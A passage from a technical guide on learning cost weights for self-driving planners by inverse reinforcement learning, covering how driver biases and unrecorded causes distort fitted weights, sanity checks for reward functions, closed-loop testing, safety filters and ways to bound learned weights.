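*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, still describes IRL as assuming that observed behaviour is approximately optimal. The exponential formula allows for mistakes, but treats mistakes of equal cost as equally likely in any direction. Real mistakes often go in one direction. A driver looking at a phone drifts towards the car ahead and brakes late, but rarely leaves too much room by accident. IRL fits this behaviour as a tolerance for short gaps and hard braking.

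Failing to notice a hazard has a similar effect. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. Hitting a parked car carried a penalty of 100 points. Driving on ice carried no penalty, but the car slipped sideways with a probability of 0.4. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice drove over two patches and risked hitting the parked cars. A method that assumes this driver saw the ice would have to explain the risk by a low collision cost or a high reward for arriving.

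Banerjee and colleagues instead take the reward as known and infer what the driver overlooks. They tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers with 125 trajectories each. The method estimated a tendency to ignore cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. They attribute this to the simulated drivers noticing parked cars anyway, because a parked car matters so much to the plan. They then applied the method to real street scenes recorded by Waymo, but software agents did the driving. The study therefore doesn't measure how much inattention distorts weights learned from people.

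Drivers may also plan only a short way ahead. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a merge with four possible sets of reward weights. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their weights. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead overtook by going off the road if their weight on speed was high enough. When the learning method was given how far ahead the driver planned, three-step driving supplied about half the information needed to identify the weights, while seven-step driving supplied almost none.

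That advantage depends on knowing that the driver is short-sighted. When the method assumed ordinary noisy choice instead, its inferences were much worse, both in the merge and in small abstract problems. Chan and colleagues found that these inferences could be worse than keeping the initial guess. In many of the abstract problems, a model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still beat the assumption of ordinary noisy choice. An engineer who knows that drivers look only a few seconds ahead should therefore probably include this in the model, even if the number of seconds is a guess.

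It is hard to learn a driver's biases from the same recordings as the weights. Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that shows why. If a method looks for the simplest joint explanation of a person's reward and biases, some explanations that fit the data perfectly will be useless. For example, "this driver wants short gaps and chooses well" may be no more complicated than "this driver wants long gaps and is often distracted". Telling the two apart requires data other than the trajectories, such as camera recordings of where the driver is looking.

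### Causes that the features omit

In the pedestrian example, nine cautious drivers in every 100 were enough to change the closeness weight from 1.34 to −0.19. Without the pedestrian in the data, drivers seem to choose the far gap for its own sake. The fit accounts for this by making closeness attractive, which makes the planner reckless.

Recordings leave out many things that drivers react to. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) points out that drone footage of a motorway doesn't show the tail light of the car in front. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how such a gap affects IRL, using an example in which the driver has two actions. The right one depends on whether the car in front is slowing down, which happens half the time. The driver sees this and always chooses correctly. Because this information is missing from the data, both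 actions appear to work every time, and IRL infers that the choice doesn't matter. A policy that always takes the same action then earns half the driver's reward.

The same book gives a contrasting example without a hidden cause. The driver takes the better action 90% of the time, and the method assumes from the start that more distance from the car in front is good. It learns to take the better action every time, so it outperforms the driver. IRL can therefore correct a driver's occasional mistakes if the data include everything the driver reacted to and the engineer already knows whether more or less of a feature is better.

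A model can omit a cause of the driver's behavior without harm if other data reveal that cause. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), a driver hears car horns that a camera-only system can't record. The system can still reproduce the driver's decisions from front, rear and side views, but without the side view it earns half the driver's reward whatever it does.

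These examples use two actions and invented probabilities, so they show how the error arises but not how large it is on the road. When Sun and colleagues added a courtesy feature, the weight on keeping close to the speed limit fell by a factor of about 100, which is better evidence of the error's size. Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, but the weights learned with and without that feature can't both be right.

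Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how much information the data might be missing. They fit an ordinary reward, keep it fixed, and then find, for each recorded episode, the smallest adjustments that make the person's choices look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the person knew something that wasn't recorded. They tested the method on simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and intensive care records, but not on driving. An engineer could use it to find junctions or streets where drivers seem to react to something unrecorded. However, the method assumes that the people are experts, so a distracted driver would also produce large adjustments.

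### Different drivers and curved costs

A single fit can misrepresent every driver in a mixed group. In the example with hurried and patient drivers, both types dislike closeness equally and differ only in how much they mind delay:

| Drivers out of 1,000 | Close gap | Middle gap | Far gap | Delay weight | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 in a hurry | 550 | 195 | 5 | 2.10 | 1.06 |
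| 250 not in a hurry | 50 | 105 | 95 | 0.31 | 1.06 |
| All 1,000 fitted together | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0.50 | −0.19 |

The joint fit gives the wrong closeness weight, though one might expect it to give 1.06 and a delay weight between the two real ones. The error arises because a single driver would be unlikely to favour the close gap so strongly and still take the far gap so often. The planner would take the new candidate with a closeness of 4, which neither type of driver would take.

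*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) calls it problematic to assume a single type of expert, because city drivers range from aggressive to cautious. Its proposed method alternates between grouping similar trajectories and fitting weights to each group. All groups share the same hard limits, such as lane boundaries. *HAD-Gen* groups vehicles by driving style first, then fits a reward to each group.

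Grouping drivers by style requires several choices from each driver. If an engineer sorted the 1,000 drivers by the one gap they took, everyone in a group would have made the same choice, and the weights would have no finite solution. Even with several choices, a patient driver who is late for work can be grouped with drivers who are usually hurried.

Curved costs can cause problems even if every driver is the same. With the curved delay cost in the first table, the true costs of the three gaps are 2, 2.69 and 3.79, which give the 60, 30 and 10% split. If these drivers valued the half-second gained at the same rate as the first second lost, the new candidate's true cost would be about 3.15, well above the close gap's 2.

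An engineer could add a feature for delay beyond the first second. The fit would then have three weights to find, but one scene with three gaps gives only two equations, so it would also need scenes with other delays. *Planning on the fast lane* (2020) argues that a single reward function often can't evaluate very different driving situations. It takes a more flexible approach, training a network to predict weights that suit the current situation. Changing the weights can approximate a curve, but the engineer then has to check the network that changes them.

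The clearest case of this kind in real driving data is Morales and Ferreri's planner, which kept the indoor vehicles at a distance between the two separations that people used. Direct measurements of errors in the weights are much rarer, because nobody knows a driver's true weights. Chan and colleagues give this as a reason for using simulated people, and most research on misspecification does the same.

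### A spread of choices and a single best one

Even a perfect model of drivers doesn't make the planner drive like them. Maximum-entropy IRL finds weights that predict how often people take each candidate, but the planner always takes the one with the lowest cost. If 60% of drivers follow closely, a fleet of cars with the fitted weights follows closely all the time. In the example, the drivers' average closeness is 1.55 and the planner's is 2. The fitted model matches the human averages only if candidates are chosen with the probabilities the formula predicts.

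The best-of-three score in Huang and colleagues' highway study can hide this difference, because it counts only the best of three trajectories, while a planner can drive only one, which may not be the best.

Choosing a plan at random according to the predicted probabilities would restore the human averages. It would also reproduce the drivers' mistakes at the rate they occurred, and a planner that makes a new plan several times a second might keep switching between gaps. If the engineer wants the planner's single choice to match the drivers' choices, maximum-margin fitting is more direct, although it largely ignores what the minority preferred.

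Always choosing the lowest-cost candidate also magnifies errors in the weights. The more candidates a planner compares, the more likely it is that one has a cost far below what a driver would assign it, and the planner will pick that one. A misspecified cost may therefore seem harmless with the highway study's 33 candidates but cause problems in a planner like Volkswagen's, which compares about 4,000.

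## Testing recovered weights before they drive a car

A fit to recorded choices can't show how a planner will behave when its candidates include trajectories nobody drove, or when its own small errors add up. Engineers can find some of the resulting faults by reading the weights and comparing a few trajectories on paper. These checks take almost no effort, so they come before simulation.

### Read the weights as trades

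Every feature that measures danger or discomfort should have a positive cost weight. If closeness has a negative weight, or a weight of exactly zero when the fit forbids negative weights, the engineer should find out why before going further.

The sizes of the weights mean little until the engineer converts them into ordinary units. Morales and Ferreri's planner for paired indoor vehicles gives a weight of 6 to straying from the vehicle's lane and 2 to error in the separation between the vehicles. It applies these weights after dividing the lane error by 0.203 metres and the separation error by 0.3 metres. The weights per metre are therefore 29.6 for lane error and 6.7 for separation error, a ratio of 4.4 rather than 3.

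People can judge a trade-off more easily than a weight. In the three-gap example, the fitted weights were 1.71 for delay and 2.97 for closeness, so moving from the middle gap to the close one adds the same penalty as 1.7 seconds of delay. The planner would halve its gap to save two seconds but not to save one. An experienced driver can say whether that is sensible.

### Check the cost function on paper

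*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight sanity checks for reward functions, which also work for cost functions. It applies them to 19 publications in which a program learned to drive by trial and error, and studies ten of those publications in detail.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of its results |
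| Preference order | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the reward function the other |
| Indifference point | More tolerance of collision risk than people would accept |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns a higher reward |
| Missing attributes | A result that matters to people but has no feature |
| Redundant attributes | Two features that measure the same result |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that somebody adjusted until the car behaved well |
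| Incomplete description | Missing details, such as the length of a time step |

Failing any of the first four means that the reward function has a fault, while the other four are warnings.

Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the lane centre or not changing lanes. Most driving planners would fail this check too, since distance from the lane centre is a common feature. Such terms are easier to justify in a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead, because its plans end too early to show whether the car arrives safely. The engineer should still look for scenes where these terms penalise the better action. For example, a cost on lane changes makes the planner less likely to move away from an erratic driver.

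Knox and colleagues checked the preference order by comparing a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher score. The one published with the driving simulator CARLA gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. A car that crashed after 500 metres would score about 501, and a parked car 0.

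An engineer can write a few dozen such pairs for a planner and compute their costs without running a simulation. One pair might be stopping at a red light and driving through it. Another might be keeping a comfortable gap and keeping the very short gap that gained only half a second in the previous section's example. If the cost function gives the dangerous trajectory in any pair the lower cost, the weights aren't ready, however well they fit the recordings.

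### Find the indifference point for collisions

An indifference point shows how much collision risk a reward function tolerates. Knox and colleagues compare staying parked with a gamble that ends in arrival with probability p and in a crash halfway with probability 1 − p. The two are equally good when

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward for the trip. The distance per collision at that point is

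(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

The first term counts the successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash.

One of the reward functions was for a turn of about 20 metres across a junction. Its estimated values were 0.8 for arriving, −10.1 for crashing and −1 for waiting until time ran out. With these values, attempting the turn scores the same on average as waiting when the probability of success is 0.835, or about five successful turns for each crash. A car that crashed once every 0.11 km would therefore score as well as one that stayed put.

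Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have rated a car as acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. This estimate depends on assumed speeds and trip lengths, and one of the nine functions was for a racing game, but better assumptions would be unlikely to close such a large gap.

The check needs adapting because a planner doesn't choose between a whole trip and staying parked. Suppose that once every kilometre the car can save two seconds by taking a risky gap. With a delay weight of 1.71 and a collision weight of 10, the planner takes the gap whenever the chance of a crash is below 2 × 1.71 / 10, or 34%. If the chance were always just below that, the car would crash about every 3 km. Limiting such crashes to one per million kilometres would require a collision weight of about 3.4 million.

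Another way to find an acceptable trade between collisions and delay is to convert both to money. Knox and colleagues note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth, for illustration, $20, a death should count as much as 580,000 hours of delay, or 66 years. Weights fitted to ordinary driving can make a collision count only as much as a few seconds of delay.

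Knox and colleagues describe their checks as only a partial test of learned rewards, and they reviewed rewards designed by people rather than fitted by IRL. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found no other framework for validating driving rewards. They object that nobody can check by hand for every bad behaviour a reward might encourage, and suggest automatically generating dangerous scenes as a first step towards a better method. Failing Knox and colleagues' checks can therefore be a reason to reject a set of weights, but passing them is not enough to clear the weights for use in a car.

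### Let the planner drive on from its own results

Morales and Ferreri's October 2026 study shows why weights that fit well still need a closed-loop test. The fitted weights made a typical recorded choice about 1.55 times as probable as equal weights did, with an average log-likelihood of −3.346 against −3.786. But the researchers had to change several weights by hand, because some faults appear only over a whole run. For example, an extra turn of two degrees per second barely affects the cost of a three-second candidate, but takes the vehicle in a full circle over three minutes.

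Four of the eight weights in the final planner are round numbers (2, 3, 3 and 6), which suggests these are the ones the researchers set by hand. The planner's good driving therefore supports the combination of learned and hand-set weights, not the learned weights alone.

The same study found that open-loop results can favour the wrong design. Morales and Ferreri compared several rules for how each vehicle anticipates its partner's next move. Under one rule, each vehicle assumes that its partner will make the worst available move. In the open-loop test, this rule came closest to the distance the drivers kept from each other, at 1.26 metres compared with the drivers' 1.44. In closed loop, it made the vehicles hesitant, and in one direction they stalled 0.42 times per run, compared with 0.08 under the rule the researchers kept. Under another rule, each vehicle expected its partner to take a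 contested gap, so both gave way. The open-loop test couldn't reveal this because the partner's movements came from the recording.

When the car behaves badly, the engineer needs to know whether the weights are the cause. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the bad trajectory just enough to remove the fault, then scoring both versions with the cost function. If the bad version scores better, the cost function is wrong. If the corrected version scores better, the planner probably never generated it, and new weights won't help.

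Some failures have nothing to do with the cost function. At one stage, Morales and Ferreri's vehicles drove into cones because obstacle data reached the planner only every few seconds. The researchers found the fault only by comparing the vehicles' positions with where they had put the cones, because checking for contact with the cones in the planner's data could not reveal it.

### Run enough tests to detect a difference

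Closed-loop results vary even when the weights stay the same. Morales and Ferreri ran one configuration in three batches, and the deepest contact with a cone was 108, 214 and 236 millimetres. This spread was larger than any difference between the rules they were comparing. They reduced the noise by pairing runs on the same obstacle layout and in the same direction, so that a difficult layout affected both versions. Before they began pairing runs, they had adopted two changes based on comparisons of only six runs, and they later had to withdraw both.

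Detecting rare failures takes far more runs. If a planner completes n runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Baidu's 3,400 simulated cases without a collision therefore can't rule out a rate of one collision in about 1,100 cases, or one every 38 hours of driving, since each case lasted about two minutes.

Showing that one version fails less often than another is harder still. Morales and Ferreri estimate that it takes about 74 runs of each version to tell a 10% stall rate from a 5% one. That looks too low, because the standard formula gives about 430 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing the runs may reduce the number, but probably not to 74.

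### Use both replayed and reacting traffic

Replayed traffic includes awkward manoeuvres that a simulator's designer might not think of, and every version of the weights is tested against the same movements. But the other cars do not react to the car under test, so the replay becomes less realistic as the planner departs from what the recorded driver did.

Replay can produce false collisions even when the car stays in its lane. If the planner drives 2 metres per second slower than the recorded driver did, a replayed car that was following 8 metres behind at the recorded driver's speed hits the planner's car after four seconds.

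Replay can also hide danger. Suppose the recorded driver merged and the car behind braked to make room. If the planner merges later and more abruptly, the car behind still brakes at the recorded time, when a real driver might not yet have reacted.

Engineers should repeat the scenes with simulated drivers who react to the car, because the results can differ a lot. Diffusion Planner, for example, scored about seven points lower on nuPlan's standard scenes when the traffic reacted. But simulated drivers who always brake in time make pushing in look safe, so some of them should brake late or not at all.

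### Build scenes that the demonstrations lack

Morales and Ferreri had used the surveyed corridor to work out where their vehicles should drive. Testing in the same corridor could not show whether the planner would work elsewhere, so they also generated four layouts of cones that nobody had driven. They placed every cone along the route, on one of the two lanes, in the centre or near an edge, and checked that it left a gap at least as wide as the narrowest one in the real corridor. The vehicles hit nothing in these layouts either, but when travelling anticlockwise they had to reverse an average of 2.8 times per run, and two of the 24 runs ended with one vehicle waiting for the other.

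The same approach works for roads. An engineer can take a recorded scene and change one thing in steps, such as the gap left by a car that cuts in, until the planner changes its choice or fails. Checking that a safe way out exists keeps the engineer from blaming the weights for a scene that no planner could handle safely. Other scenes worth testing are those where sets of weights that fit the recordings equally well lead to different choices, and those with speeds or road layouts that the recordings don't include.

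Ordinary recordings rarely contain emergencies, but test scenes for them can come from research on crash avoidance. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) simulated three kinds of conflict: a car ahead brakes hard, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, or a car turns out of a side road without giving way. They varied the speeds and following gaps to make 28 versions of the first conflict, and used three angles for the oncoming car in the second.

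### Compare with the old weights and a competent driver

The old weights are the most useful comparison for a release decision, because the rest of the car can stay the same. The engineer should also inspect each scene in which the new weights do worse, because a little extra comfort in a thousand scenes could offset a new collision in the average.

Comparing the car's crash record with that of human drivers takes far more driving. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) reported that over more than 220 million miles without a human driver, its cars had been in 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and in 82% fewer crashes causing any reported injury. These results cover the whole system, so nobody can tell from them whether one set of weights is better than another. A company also couldn't collect such evidence before releasing new weights.

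Testers can compare the planner with a computer model of a good driver in the same simulated emergency. Waymo (2022) used a model called NIEON, which represents a driver who is never impaired and always watches the conflict, unlike any real person. NIEON mainly models when a driver would react. Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which also models how the driver's beliefs change as the situation develops and whether the driver brakes, swerves or does both. The company uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

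ReD comes from research by Schumann and colleagues at Waymo and Delft University of Technology. Their simulated driver keeps to a plan until enough evidence builds up that it will end badly. In one test, the driver took 1.4 seconds to respond when the car ahead braked, with 0.6 seconds to notice the braking, 0.6 seconds to adopt a new plan and 0.2 seconds to move from one pedal to the other. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in the first two conflicts, and with the same settings it also closely matched human behaviour in the third.

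Waymo describes ReD as a careful and competent driver, but matching it isn't always good enough. When the oncoming car crossed at the middle of the three angles, most people in a driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 51.6%. A self-driving car could consider even more plans, so the model is best used as a minimum standard. If the model avoids a collision that the planner doesn't, the planner needs correcting, but if both collide, the crash may still have been avoidable.

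The comparison should also begin well before the emergency. If the model takes over when the car is already tailgating, it may crash too, and the planner's short gap would then seem acceptable. Waymo says ReD can model how a driver avoids getting into a conflict, but Schumann and colleagues set the following gap themselves in their braking tests, so those tests don't show whether it can. For the other two conflicts, they compared the model with only 21 to 26 drivers per version, and the other car never reacted. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so a company may need permission or its own version to use such a model in product testing.

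The natural test of a planner's driving style is whether it differs from human drivers more than they differ from each other, although similarity to humans is a poor measure of safety. In every condition Morales and Ferreri tested, the planner's distribution of speeds was closer to that of the drivers than a typical pair's was to that of all the other drivers. The planner's sideways spacing was well outside the human range, but partly because the formation was better suited to conversation. An engineer who finds such a difference should ask whether it matters to passengers or other road users before trying to remove it.

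### Signs that should stop a release

Engineers should set the limits before they see the results, when they have less reason to excuse a failure. Any of the following should stop a release:

- A danger or discomfort has a negative weight, or a weight of zero that nobody can explain.
- The cost function ranks a clearly dangerous trajectory above a safe one.
- The planner would accept more collision risk than the agreed limit in order to save time.
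- Refitting the weights without some of the drivers changes what the car does in a safety test.
- The car collides in a scene where the old weights or the reference driver avoided a collision.
- The car drifts, stalls or keeps changing its mind in long runs, even if its single plans look good.
- The car is safe only when the simulated drivers around it react perfectly.
- The tests include too few runs to rule out a failure rate above the agreed limit.

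Adjusting one weight after a failure until the scene passes is a form of trial and error. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward designed this way may suit only the situations used to adjust it, and all eight teams that told them how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. Some changes by hand may be unavoidable, as they were for the paired vehicles. After any change, the engineer should freeze the planner and repeat all the tests, including some on scenes not used in the adjustment.

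## Limiting what the learned weights may decide

Tests reveal wrong weights only in the scenes that engineers thought to include. A planner should therefore stay safe even when some of its weights are wrong. Fixed rules can reject candidate plans that would cause a collision or break traffic law, leaving the learned weights to choose among the rest. Engineers can also keep the learned weights close to values they already trust, or add guidance that demonstrations can't supply. Each of these measures reduces comfort or progress somewhat, or takes engineering time.

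### Removing unsafe candidates before scoring

DriveIRL, Motional's planner, has a safety filter that checks whether the car could still stop safely after following a candidate for one more second. Phan-Minh and colleagues apply the same rule to every candidate before scoring:

1. Assume that all other vehicles start braking now at 3.5 m/s².
2. Follow the candidate for one second.
3. Then brake along the same path at 2.5 m/s², with jerk limited to 3.5 m/s³.
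4. Remove the candidate if the distance to the road user ahead ever falls below 1.5 metres.

The planner replans well before the second is over, so if the other vehicles behave as assumed, it always has a safe stop left over from the previous plan.

Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The vehicle ahead would stop in 32 metres. If the car held its speed for a second and then braked as the rule prescribes, it would need 65 metres. The gap must cover the difference of 33 metres plus the 1.5 metres to spare, so it has to be about 35 metres. Other candidates need different gaps:

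| What the candidate does in the first second | Smallest gap that passes the filter |
|---|---|
| Accelerates at 1.5 m/s² | 55 m |
| Holds its speed | 35 m |
| Brakes at 1 m/s² | 25 m |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 17 m |

In an earlier example, the fit gave closeness a negative weight, so the planner favoured short gaps. With this filter, such a planner would settle about 35 metres behind the vehicle ahead. The wrong weight would still keep the car at the shortest gap the filter allows, but at this speed that gap is 2.3 seconds.

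That gap is longer than the two seconds that driving instructors commonly teach, and other drivers will move into it. If one cuts in 15 metres ahead at the same speed, even braking at 2 m/s² fails the check, so the car has to brake harder. Phan-Minh and colleagues write that the filter does not compromise comfort, but in their simulations the comfort and progress scores were each 0.015 lower with the filter.

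The guarantee also depends on the assumed braking. On a dry road, the driver ahead can brake at 7 m/s² in an emergency and stop in 16 metres instead of 32. The car would then hit that vehicle if it braked at only 2.5 m/s². But the planner's hardest-braking candidate reaches 5 m/s², which would stop the car about three metres short of the vehicle, even after a one-second delay and with the same limit on jerk. The filter has this safety margin because it assumes weaker braking for its own car than the planner can use.

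The filter checks only the distance to the road user ahead and leaves everything else to the weights or to other rules. It doesn't check how closely the car passes a cyclist, whether another car will come out of a side road, or how fast the car is going. It also relies on the same perception software as the cost function, so neither accounts for a vehicle that the sensors miss.

A filter can keep a safe candidate only if the generator proposes one. Abouelazm and colleagues show a scene at a red light in which every candidate from SparseDrive, a neural planner, enters the junction, so filtering them could not leave a lawful one. The generator should therefore always include a firm stop, and engineers have to decide in advance what the car does if even the stop fails the check.

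### Fixed rules and bounded weights

A planner needs fixed rules for traffic law, because a model fitted to human driving also learns the exceptions drivers make. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) used recorded drives to learn logical rules for scoring trajectories. In almost every run, it found a rule that lets a car exceed the speed limit when overtaking. This rule probably describes the drivers accurately, but speeding to overtake is illegal in most places.

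An absolute rule can leave the car stuck. If a parked van blocks the lane on a road with a solid centre line, a planner that may never cross the line will wait until the van leaves. Engineers then have to write an exception, such as allowing the car to cross at low speed when the other lane is clear, and test it like any other part of the planner.

Some designers use a very large penalty instead. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, whose language model sets cost weights from passengers' requests, calculate the cost of collision risk in two parts:

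risk cost = soft weight × collision probability + hard weight, if that probability is above a set threshold

The language model can change the soft weight but not the hard one. It rates each adjustable weight from 1 to 10. The program divides each rating by the average rating, then multiplies the expert's value for that weight by the result. With six ratings, each weight stays between about an eighth of the expert's value and four times that value.

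These limits didn't prevent the simulated collision during a merge. In that drive, the soft collision weight equaled the expert's, but the weight on keeping up speed was 40% above the expert's and the penalty on acceleration was 40% below. Limits on single weights therefore don't guarantee a safe combination. The hard penalty didn't prevent the collision either. Such a penalty can't help if the predicted probability is too low, or if every trajectory the planner sampled is above the threshold.

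Abouelazm and colleagues limit the cost itself, which their network sets between 0 and 100 at each moment of a trajectory. When an outside signal, such as a message from a traffic light, marks a moment as unsafe, the program raises the cost:

new cost = (1 − E) × learned cost + E × 100

E is 0 if the signal allows the movement and 1 if it forbids it. But by default, the planner averages the cost over the trajectory. In a plan with six time steps, one forbidden step adds at most 17 points to the average, and a candidate could offset that with lower costs in the other five. If a rule is meant to be absolute, it is safer to remove any candidate that breaks it.

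### Starting from the engineers' own weights

A company with a hand-tuned planner can start the fit from its existing weights, which reflect years of testing. In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) did this with the Milton Keynes recordings. They first trained a neural network to copy the hand-made cost map and then refined it with maximum-entropy IRL.

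Their reason was that IRL corrects the network only in places that the demonstrations or the planner's own paths visit. For example, nobody drives up stairs, so the network learns little about them. Copying the hand-made map first gives the network a training signal everywhere. The refined network's predicted paths were an average distance of 0.182 from the human ones, compared with 0.218 for a network trained from scratch and 0.286 for the hand-made map.

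The refinement also corrected some of the engineers' mistakes. Their map marked an area as blocked if the laser points there differed too much in height, which ruled out slopes and underpasses but left some stairs marked as drivable. In the scenes that Wulfmeier and colleagues show, the refined network treats slopes as drivable and stairs as obstacles. But all the learned maps have false obstacles beginning about 13 metres from the vehicle, where the demonstrations ended.

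If the cost is a weighted sum and large weights are penalized, training reaches the same answer from any starting point, so starting from the engineers' weights doesn't change the result. Those weights have to go into the penalty instead, which becomes λ times the sum of the squared differences between the learned weights and the engineers' weights. A weight that the data can't determine then stays near the engineers' value instead of shrinking towards zero. For example, if the engineers had set the collision weight to 3.4 million, training on ordinary recordings would leave it there.

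Menner, Berntorp and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning*, let the influence of the starting values fade as a driver supplies more data. Their planner at Mitsubishi Electric has four requirements: stay near the lane centre, hold a set speed, limit acceleration and keep a safe distance. It learns how much deviation from each requirement the driver tolerates, so a small tolerance works like a large cost weight. It also learns settings such as the following time at which the driver starts to react to another car. For these settings, the share that comes from the driver's own data after t minutes of driving is

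t² / (t² + 25)

This share is 4% after one minute, 50% after five and 97% after thirty. If the common following time is 5 seconds and the driver's data suggest 3, the planner uses 4.9 seconds after one minute, 4 after five and 3.05 after thirty. The starting values therefore protect against errors from too little data, but if a driver habitually follows too closely, the car will still learn to do the same after enough driving.

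Menner and colleagues leave the planner's safety constraints out of the learning for this reason, and their results show why those constraints matter. One of their five drivers, who had professional test-driving training, cornered hard in the simulator. On a simulated circle with a radius of 25 metres, the planner fitted to this driver averaged 48.2 km/h, while the one fitted to the most cautious driver averaged 13.8 km/h. At 48.2 km/h the sideways acceleration is 7.2 m/s², which is probably more than the tyres could provide on many wet roads. Menner and colleagues present the test as evidence that the planners adapt to new curves, and four of the five did slow down considerably. The fifth, fitted to the driver who cornered hard, would need a limit on cornering speed that accounts for the road surface.

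### Treating the engineers' cost function as evidence

Engineers can also be wrong about their own cost function, because they tested it only in certain scenes. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the function as evidence of what the engineers wanted. It assumes they probably chose weights that produced good behaviour in their tests, so any other weights that would have produced equally good behaviour there remain possible.

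Suppose the engineers tested only the three-gap scene and chose a closeness weight 2.5 times the delay weight. The car took the middle gap, as they wanted. Any ratio between one and four would have given the same result, so the method keeps that whole range. The car then meets the parked van from the earlier example, where waiting takes three seconds. With the delay weight at 1, the costs are:

| Closeness weight | Cost of squeezing past | Cost of waiting | Loss from the wrong choice |
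|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5, if the car waits |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 3, if the car squeezes past |

A planner designed to keep its largest possible loss small will wait. The method is most useful for features that never varied in the tests. If no test included ice, the engineers' zero weight on ice doesn't show whether they would mind the car driving over it, so a cautious planner avoids ice.

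But a cautious planner may also avoid harmless things missing from the tests, such as steam from a manhole. The 2017 work used small grid worlds, where such caution does little harm. On a busy road, a car that stops for steam may be hit from behind. Inverse reward design probably works better for finding scenes in which engineers should clarify what they want than for making decisions while the car is moving.

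### Comparisons, corrections and spoken requests

People can judge trajectories that they would never drive. In ranked preferences, a person sees two trajectories, A and B, and picks the better one. The usual model is maximum-entropy IRL with only two options:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(cost of A − cost of B))

The faulty fit with the negative closeness weight gave a very short gap a cost of −1.02 and the ordinary close gap a cost of −0.38, so it predicts that 65% of people would prefer the very short gap. If 90 of 100 passengers choose the ordinary close gap, the engineer knows the weights are wrong, even though no recording contained the very short gap.

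Each answer carries little information, so it helps to ask about trajectories that plausible weights rank differently. Comparisons also can't determine how large the collision weight should be, because people will prefer almost any delay to a crash, which again pushes the weight towards infinity. And someone watching a video may accept a manoeuvre that would frighten them in the car.

A person in the car can correct the planner by steering, but a single turn of the wheel changes several features. Suppose a driver steers away from a traffic cone and into a puddle. A program that learns only from the steering may infer that the driver likes puddles. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the correction with what the driver says. A language model estimates which features the remark concerns and how their weights should change, and rates its confidence. After "Stay away from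 the cones", the weight on cones changes a lot and the weight on puddles hardly at all. After a vague remark such as "Be careful", the program relies more on the steering.

In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.08 with steering and speech, against 0.59 with steering alone. On a busier four-lane road, the error was 0.21 with both and 0.20 with speech alone, so adding steering didn't reduce it. In a study with 15 people at a driving simulator, however, combining the two gave a significantly lower error than either alone. The participants also preferred the combination, though they didn't find it significantly easier to use.

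The participants had seen the target driving before they began, so the study shows that people can communicate a preference this way, but not that what they ask for is safe. Processing a remark also took roughly three to six seconds, in which a car at 54 km/h covers 40 to 90 metres. A remark can improve how the car passes later cones, but it comes too late for the one directly ahead. Passengers' requests should therefore change only the weights for comfort and style, within limits that engineers have tested in combination.

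### Learning which candidates are unsafe

Xiong and colleagues learn scoring rules that engineers can read. They start from 63 conditions, such as approaching a stop sign, and 20 requirements, such as staying on the road. Their program learns from successful drives alone which requirements apply under which conditions, along with thresholds such as the highest comfortable acceleration. Because the training data contain no bad driving, the program could satisfy every example with rules that are always true, and it did so in one test. Xiong and colleagues prevent this by steadily tightening the thresholds and favouring rules that require several things at once.

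The table gives closed-loop scores on nuPlan, where 1 is perfect. All three methods chose from the same 15 candidates.

| Scoring method | Other traffic replays its recording | Other traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Rules written by experts | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The learned rules clearly beat the neural network but only narrowly beat the expert rules. With a simpler candidate generator, their lead over the expert rules grew to 0.06. The test was also easier than real driving, because the scorer was given the other cars' movements for the next four seconds. People had to design the conditions and requirements, so no rule will cover a danger that these don't describe.

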